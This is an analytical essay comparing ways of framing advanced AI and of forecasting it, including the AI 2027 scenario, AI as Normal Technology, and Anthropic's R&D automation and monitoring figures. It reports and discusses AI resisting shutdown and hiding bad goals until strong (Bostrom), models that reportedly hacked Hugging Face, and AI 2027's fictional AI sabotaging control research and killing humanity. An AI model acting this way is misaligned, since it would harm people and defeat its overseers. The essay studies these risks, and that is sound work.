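Researchers have measured what people say about AI much better than how that talk affects what they do. Anthis and colleagues analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, looking for frames, the patterns of interpretation people use to make sense of events. They found three main debates: whether developers design AI's abilities or let them emerge through scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether society should slow AI development down or speed it up. This is good evidence that the frames exist and circulate. But they designed the study to build a theory rather than test one, and it can't show that a particular frame changed a law or an investment.

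*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises work by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read AI policies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this creates a lock-in, because investments need returns and politicians have to keep their promises. Anyone can check the wording of the policies, but the lock-in is an inference from it. A government might call AI "inevitable" to justify spending it had already decided on for other reasons.

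Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more broadly that competing stories about AI risk each portray the future as fixed, which narrows the policies that governments consider. Their evidence is one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. But they also report that the first camp calls for an "off switch" and a possible international halt, and that the third holds that people can refuse harmful technology. Neither position makes sense if AI's path is inevitable. Three texts also can't show what officials read or which options they dropped as a result.

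Fisher and Severini's account of expert surveys has a similar gap. Bostrom used such surveys in 2014 to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts had absorbed singularity thinking, so their answers repeated an old belief but looked like independent evidence for it. They point out that only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. Those figures are good reasons to doubt that the sample was representative, but they don't show where the respondents got their opinions.

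Researchers could test whether the word "singularity" affects decisions by giving randomly chosen officials the same facts about AI, described to some as an approaching singularity and to others as a gradual change. All of them would then divide a budget between faster development, safety research and help for displaced workers. If the two groups' budgets barely differed, the word would matter less than its critics think. A large difference would show that wording can sway decisions in a test, but not how much it has swayed real ones.

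## Which other ways of understanding advanced AI are in use?

Planners have to make assumptions about what advanced AI will be, even if they never mention a singularity. A law written for one very capable agent, for example, would not suit ten thousand commercial services well. Four ways of understanding advanced AI are common in research. Some researchers picture it as a single superintelligent agent, some as many specialised services, and some as a general-purpose technology that spreads slowly. Others focus on how people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions. These approaches overlap, and many researchers use more than one.

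### A single superintelligent agent

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known account of advanced AI as an agent that pursues goals. Bostrom worries about an AI that plans better than any person and need not care about people at all. He argues that an extremely intelligent system can have almost any goal, so making it more intelligent won't make it kinder. He also argues that nearly every goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help it achieve that goal.

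The mechanism is Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom expresses its speed as the effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Sarma and colleagues give Bostrom's scale for how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes: fast means minutes to days, moderate means months to years, and slow means decades to centuries. A fast step would leave rivals no time to catch up, so one project could gain a lasting lead, and its system's goals would determine much of what happened next.

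One recent incident fits this picture, though it is weak evidence of a lasting goal. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. Ordinary software doesn't break into another company's computers on its own initiative, but a badly chosen task can also lead a system to do something outrageous once.

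People who use this lens watch the leading laboratory closely and can easily neglect competitors, customers and governments. Their view is also hard to test. Bostrom warns that a system with bad goals might behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly. If he is right, good behaviour in tests should not reassure anyone, and it is hard to name an observation that should.

### Many specialised services

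The engineer Eric Drexler objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that nobody needs to build such an agent to get the benefits of one. Customers want a translation, a chip layout or a diagnosis, and developers can build systems that do these jobs within a set time and budget. Together, enough of these services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, although none of them would have aims beyond its task. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

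He accepted that AI would speed up AI research, but he described that research as a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, writing the code and running the tests, which separate services gradually automate. Progress could then become very fast while people still chose what to build. He therefore worried less about a machine pursuing its own goals than about what people might do with cheap, powerful services.

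The best evidence for Drexler's view is that companies use large numbers of AI systems for limited tasks under supervision. The view is weakest in assuming that tasks will stay limited. Running a business for a year is also a service, and a system that did it well would need plans, a memory and considerable freedom. Customers keep handing over longer tasks, so Drexler's services could become more like Bostrom's agents without anyone deciding to build one. Services that each do their own job properly can also interact badly, as automated trading programs have done in stock markets.

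### A technology that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, distinguishes three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A hospital can't change how it treats patients as quickly as a laboratory can release a model, because it has to check that the system is safe, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, with people increasingly employed to direct and control AI systems.

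History is on their side to some extent. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where gains in productivity came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They also report three studies of AI itself:

- Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more work, and did it better, on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them.
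- In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.
- Researchers in Denmark found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

All three studies cover tools from early 2025 or before, so they provide little evidence about current systems. People who expect rapid change reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about companies reorganising around chatbots, which is much harder than signing up for one.

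The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, published a reply called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They reject the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. They also object to the view that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The rest of their criticism concerns safety. They don't think people can rely on controlling AI without also giving it the right goals, and they don't think governments should put off preparing for risks because these seem speculative or distant. (These are the critics' summaries of the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor might word some of them differently.)

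Slow adoption also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before adoption. A dangerous system could do damage from inside the company that built it while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy it.

In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. If one camp expects a transformation in 2030 because AI will speed up its own development, and the other expects it in 2070 because of bottlenecks that AI can't remove, neither explanation gives a planner a reason to choose 2050, the average of the two dates.

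### A gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a catastrophe that could happen without a single dominant system or a sudden takeover. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and makes the decisions, that need disappears. Jedlička summarises how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then managers. In culture, AI-made content crowds out human work and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy in which citizens no longer take part. Each change reinforces the others, and the result may be impossible to reverse.

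The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a different slow route to disaster, in which moderate harms accumulate. She lists manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of these would destroy a society by itself, but together they could weaken it so much that it collapsed after a shock it would once have survived. Institutions break down in this account, whereas in Kulveit's they might keep working perfectly well but no longer serve people.

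Most of the evidence for a gradual loss is indirect. Governments that live on oil revenue often depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and co-authors fear roughly the same thing on a larger scale. Their account is useful because it covers dangers that remain even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Its main omission, as Jedlička argues, is organised resistance by the people who are losing out. It is also hard to tell when the process has begun, because people have handed decisions to machines for decades, from credit scoring to navigation, often gladly.

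### Dafoe's case for several lenses

In a 2020 essay, "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact", Allan Dafoe, then head of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, compared three ways of understanding advanced AI: as superintelligence, as an "ecology" of many different AI systems (close to Drexler's view), and as a general-purpose technology. He noted that many people concerned with the long-term future had come to the subject through the idea of superintelligence.

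Dafoe's argument starts with the risks people notice from each perspective. People who think about superintelligence worry about a system that escapes control, or about whoever controls it. People who think about an ecology or a general-purpose technology are more likely to notice inequality, surveillance by authoritarian governments, unstable relations between nuclear powers, and competition that forces everyone to give up things they value. Some of these could do permanent damage even without superintelligence. A research field that used only one perspective would have nobody ready to advise on the risks noticed from the others.

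He also thought that much of the value of research lies in the people it trains. Nobody in 2020 could know which AI decisions governments would face in 2030, so a report written for one decision might never be used. Researchers with expertise, contacts and a good reputation could help with whatever decisions came up.

Researchers who study labour markets are unavailable to study how to control superintelligence, so someone who is nearly certain that Bostrom is right should accept less variety than Dafoe recommends. Dafoe's argument is persuasive mainly for people who are unsure, and for organisations that can divide the work between several teams.

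### RAND's three groups of experts

Sarma and colleagues group experts by what they expect to happen rather than by what they think AI is. Scaling maximalists think today's methods, with more computing power and modest improvements, will lead to AGI. Paradigm shift advocates think something important is still missing. Economic skeptics doubt that AGI, whenever it comes, would quickly transform the economy.

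| Group | View of today's methods | Date | Implications for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Enough, with incremental improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid change |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Need targeted new designs | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocates, skeptical end | Face fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI, avoid over-preparing and fund varied research |
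| Economic skeptics | Progress may be fast | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Separate capability from impact and respond to job losses as they appear |

The review's example of a scaling maximalist is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and its main example of a paradigm shift advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the world works, have no sensory experience of it and can't plan. He proposes systems that learn by observing the world and forming abstract representations of it, instead of predicting the next word. He and Amodei disagree more about method than about dates, since in 2024 LeCun thought that human-level AI might take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

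Maximalists and paradigm shift advocates disagree about when AGI will exist, while economic skeptics make a claim about what happens afterwards, so the skeptics don't belong on the same scale. The answers to these two questions can be combined freely. For example, someone could expect AGI only in 2060 and still think that it would change everything within a year. RAND's table makes such combinations hard to see because it lists fast adoption among the maximalists' assumptions. Planners would do better to ask each adviser when they expect AGI and what they expect to happen afterwards than to ask which group they belong to.

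On the question of methods, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle genuinely new problems, rather than just score higher on familiar ones. They think the argument about the economy will be harder to settle, because both sides expect rapid early use and little effect on national statistics at first. Settling it might take far more capable systems.

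### Where two rival camps agree

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on. They were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, co-written with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 side. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

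All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top human experts, so that it can do almost everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that when AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another part, and that when it automates one part of AI research, something else will limit the pace of research. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.

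The group expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, though the *AI 2027* members agreed "only barely". Their median dates at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their medians when they published the scenario.

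They also agree that governments should build up technical expertise, require developers to be open about safety, support independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Alignment is still unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Everyone in the group thinks a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, including the two who don't expect one.

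| Question | *AI 2027* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Where could strong AGI come from? | AI companies, especially once AI automates their research | Long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace |
| What happens if AI improves AI? | Probably a rapid gain in capability | Outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, slow it down |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is near | Little about whether AI can do the corresponding job |
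| When will AI become reliable at everyday tasks? | Plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | Probably much later |
| Is control enough without alignment? | Only for weaker systems | Alignment helps, but other controls can manage much of the risk |

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This bold prediction shows how much people who share short-term forecasts can still disagree about the long term.

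The common ground may already have shrunk. The group signed the statement shortly after its *AI 2027* members had pushed their dates back, but by early 2026 Kokotajlo had brought his date for an automated coder forward by more than a year. The group also expected that AI short of strong AGI would not work on its own for long periods. In tests, models now complete software tasks that would take a person 16 hours, although the two sides dispute how well this carries over to ordinary work.

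Five authors also can't represent the whole field. None of them defended LeCun's position or the view that AI development should be halted altogether. Their shared policies are promising because they suit two very different futures, but a planner would need to test them against other futures too.

### Anthropic's figures through each lens

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic published some such evidence in September 2026. The main result, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, is that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

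Anthropic rated its AI R&D work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal messages and documents that more than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above. None of the areas measured had reached AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

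The share of work that AI leads and the speed of progress are different measures. If the 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to the company's staff and to results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and a broader range that allowed for other doubts was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and very little to growth in computing power. On these central figures, AI alone had increased the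 company's pace by a factor of about 1.7, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a doubling.

Even under generous assumptions, Claude's "leads" share could produce a factor of only 1.35, not 1.7, so much of the gain must come from work in which Claude only assists. When METR asked, it also found that researchers at Anthropic used the models mainly as assistants.

METR's index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its case. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves outsiders relying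 on METR's word. Epoch's public index hardly sped up over a similar period, although it tracks the best released model from any company rather than Anthropic's own progress.

People who use different lenses can accept all of these numbers and still expect different things.

| Lens | What stands out | What to expect next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Claude's "leads" share went from under 1% to 26% in six months | AI starts to do research without people, and one company pulls ahead | AI does nearly all the research, but the pace barely changes or rivals keep up |
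| Specialised services | Thousands of agents work on separate tasks under supervision | AI automates more tasks while people choose the aims | One long-running agent with broad goals outperforms any combination of limited services |
| Slow-spreading technology | No area of work runs without people | The share rises much faster than the pace, and other industries lag behind | AI improves itself without people, or hospitals change as quickly as software companies |
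| Gradual loss of influence | AI does more of the work, and people mostly supervise | People approve more and decide less | AI does most of the work for years while people keep real control of the decisions |

These views can lead to very different interpretations of the same figure. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic workplace data showing that the company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. To Narayanan and Kapoor, this would look like a typical bottleneck, with the organisation working more slowly than the machines. Someone who shares Bostrom's worries would notice that an agent could do up to five times as much in the same session without the waits, so the pace might jump once people were no longer involved. Kulveit and co-authors would ask how long a company under competitive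 pressure will accept the delay.

Drexler's view best describes how the work is organised. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before they took it. The Hugging Face break-in fits his view less well, because it suggests that giving a system a limited task doesn't always limit what it does.

The monitoring is also the best evidence here for a gradual loss of influence. Anthropic's software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person, or one in 2,000. People now depend on AI to decide which of AI's actions they see, which may be sensible, since nobody could read all the transcripts. Junior staff's share of Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen from 27% to 9%. If other companies do the same, fewer people will learn the work well enough to check it.

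METR's figure of 1.9 is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. In the joint statement, they and their opponents expected automation to speed up research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". Nobody defined "dramatically", so a factor of two may or may not count as dramatic. They have been more definite about AI that improves itself, acknowledging that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves this. Asterisk, the magazine that published the joint statement, reproduces that passage in a footnote.

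In June, Anthropic described three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*: progress stalls, AI makes people far more productive while they keep control of the direction, or AI fully takes over its own improvement. Anthropic placed itself in the second. By September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. METR's estimate supports a speed-up, but because it covers the whole year, it can't confirm a sudden change in the summer.

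Watching only for AL5 would be a mistake. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. As an earlier trigger, Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether this has happened depends on what "substantially" means. If AI has to lead the research, Anthropic is about halfway there, but if collaboration is enough, it passed the threshold some time ago.

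Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measurements that could distinguish the lenses better than a single share can. One is the fraction of AI R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps pace. If capital's share rose but progress didn't speed up, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks. If progress accelerated while oversight fell behind, both Bostrom's fears and Kulveit's would look more plausible. Telling those two apart would require further evidence about what the systems were trying to do.

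Better measurements may not settle the largest disagreement in time. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance and hard to rule out.

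## What happens when one detailed scenario gets most of the attention?

The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence between mid-2025 and the end of 2027.

By early 2026 in the story, AI has made software research about 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 it comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. The AI then improves itself faster and faster. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control, and one employee resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

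The story has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI designs a successor that shares its own goals, robots build factories that make more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, describes the likely result of successful alignment as something like "technofeudalism", with a small group of technology owners and officials holding most of the power.

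### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen did most of the work on the scenario, with Romeo Dean part-time. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and more than 100 people commented on the text. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote it to be more engaging.

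Most of the scenario sets described so far use a few stories to cover a range of uncertainties. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose one path because they find most claims about the future too vague to check. Their stated goal is predictive accuracy, so their work is a forecast as well as a scenario. They also expected that filling in every month would reveal connections they had missed. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland adds that a story feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument.

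They wrote the race ending first. They added the second partly to show what success might look like, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. For a while they also tried to write a version in which the world slows down long enough to solve alignment properly, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. Discovering that difficulty is a useful result of writing a scenario, although it is evidence about what they find believable rather than about what governments will do.

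A detailed story can't just string together the most likely events. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. The story therefore had to include some things that its authors thought individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, which is the story's most memorable event.

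AI Futures Project is least sure of the most dramatic part of its story. Its *About Us* says the group's tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The group has run the exercise more than 30 times from that point. Sometimes governments hand all the power to the leading company, sometimes somebody invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. A reader of only the published story knows two of the possible endings.

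### The most likely year and the median

The 2027 in the title was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, but many readers took it to mean that they were confident about that year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was 50% likely to have happened, were later. The mode and median differ when a distribution is skewed, as in this invented example for the arrival of AGI.

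| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Running total | 5% | 25% | 40% | 52% | 62% | 70% | 82% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while thinking there is an 80% chance that it will arrive in another year or never.

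Suppose that new evidence shifts the whole distribution a year later, so the mode moves from 2027 to 2028 and the median from 2029 to 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a three-year delay, although the forecast has moved by only one year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* accuses the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* of making this kind of comparison in their coverage of a new model, and of attributing Lifland's results to Kokotajlo.

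The authors share the blame for the newspapers' mistakes. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained at the launch that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would be annoying. A long, detailed scenario is harder to update than a forecast, because moving the story by a year means rewriting much of it. The newspapers made their mistakes even though the authors mentioned the difference in a footnote and, on November 22, 2025, added a clearer note to the introduction: "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication".

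Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. These changes were small compared with an earlier one by Kokotajlo, whose 2018 view corresponded to a median of roughly 2070 and whose median had fallen to 2030 by November 2020. It reached 2027 by the end of 2022. In spring 2026 both men moved their dates for the automated coder earlier again.

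### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the new detail must be true as well as everything else in the story. People still often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

In one experiment, 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference estimated the probability of events in 1983. One group considered a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. The second scenario required both events to happen, but it was easier to believe because an invasion is a reason to suspend relations.

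Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. Critics reply that some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That objection is weaker against the Poland experiment, because nobody in it saw both descriptions.

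The wording of the question also affects how often people make this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about 25% made the error. Readers of a scenario could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures all of its events happen.

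Picturing an event can have a similar effect even without extra detail. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. As he reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. He found much the same in a second experiment, about a college football team's season.

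Imagining an outcome can also change what people do. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory and colleagues, some residents of an Arizona city heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who had imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about them.

The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. If this carries over to AI, a slow loss of human influence may get too little attention because it is harder to picture than a biological weapon. None of these experiments concerned AI, though, and most involved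 a brief exercise rather than a long text that readers could argue with.

### Ten steps at 80%

A common way to cast doubt on a detailed scenario is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This is a good reminder for readers who believed the whole story because they found each step convincing.

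But the steps in a story usually depend on one another. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each step is 98% likely, and a 50% chance that it will be slow, in which case each is 62% likely. Each step still has an overall probability of 80%, but the chance of all ten is now about 41%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. (If each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, then 11% is correct. A critic who multiplies has to say which kind of probability the 80% is.)

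The calculation is also unfair if the author claims only that events will go roughly this way. With ten independent steps at 80% each, the chance that at least eight happen is about 68%. In *AI 2027*, China closes the gap by stealing a model, but the race would be just as tight if Chinese engineers caught up by themselves. Lifland likewise regards the biological weapon as one of many possible methods, because he thinks the danger comes from handing control to misaligned systems.

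If a scenario's main claim doesn't depend on its details, getting those details right is only weak evidence for the claim, which needs its own argument.

### How the predictions have done

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. By his team's account, he got many things wrong but correctly anticipated AI systems that reason in steps, the use of more computing power when answering, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological zones, which has not happened to nearly that extent. The record is impressive for one person, but people remember the scenario partly because it did well, and most of its successes concern technology rather than politics.

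AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first nine months of the newer scenario with actual events. Progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The authors graded their own work, but they used the less flattering of two methods. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and averaging all 15 individually would have given 75%. They also thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, though they admitted that some had been easy.

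| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the large miss on SWE-bench. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems in February 2026 and, as The Decoder reported, found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a perfect programmer might have scored only around 84%. For 2026, revenue is again ahead of the scenario and valuation is behind it. The scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion. Axios reported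 in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, while Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

If events had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so it put the jump slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Its more recent estimate of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace would make these dates earlier.

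People with a similar outlook also forecast 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. So far, nothing has discredited the early part of the story. But someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be wrong about an intelligence explosion or a superintelligent system's goals, and no one has a track record of forecasting either.

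### The curve behind the date

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements, which made it look more like a study than a story. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2025) examined the code behind one of them. This supplement estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

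In one of their methods, the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to the faster-than-exponential path described earlier, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity before the end of 2029 whatever the starting horizon. titotal points out that one could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before 2030. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

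The 10% had no clear source, and the original code didn't vary it, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. As one argument for a curve of this shape, the forecasters noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this counts against such a curve, because it would make recent progress look faster than it was.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points, paid the critic $500 and dropped the argument about release dates. They also agreed that a graph they had circulated wasn't typical of the model's output. They kept the curve, arguing that very long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. An AI that can do a 100-year project has probably learned most of what a 1,000-year project needs, but moving from one-day to ten-day projects may require new skills. Their revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030, and a chance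 of roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. In July Lifland moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

The critic was right that the forecasters had chosen the shape of the curve rather than measured it. This doesn't show that the shape is wrong, and on a related question events have since favoured the forecasters. titotal warned that the faster growth of 2024 might be temporary, but METR's later measurements are consistent with a doubling time of about three months since then. (That supports a steeper exponential, not a curve that reaches infinity.)

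The timelines model also influenced the story less than readers might suppose. Lifland says the team made its timelines forecast late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have been a lot of work, so the supplement mainly explained their reasoning. An error in the code therefore does little to undermine the scenario, and the code's existence shouldn't have made anyone much more confident in the scenario either.

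The model received this scrutiny partly because it was famous, which is one advantage of a single well-known scenario. Luck also played a part, since the critic had at first meant to ignore the work and did the analysis in spare time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely stress-test influential AI forecasts, as others do for climate and economic models.

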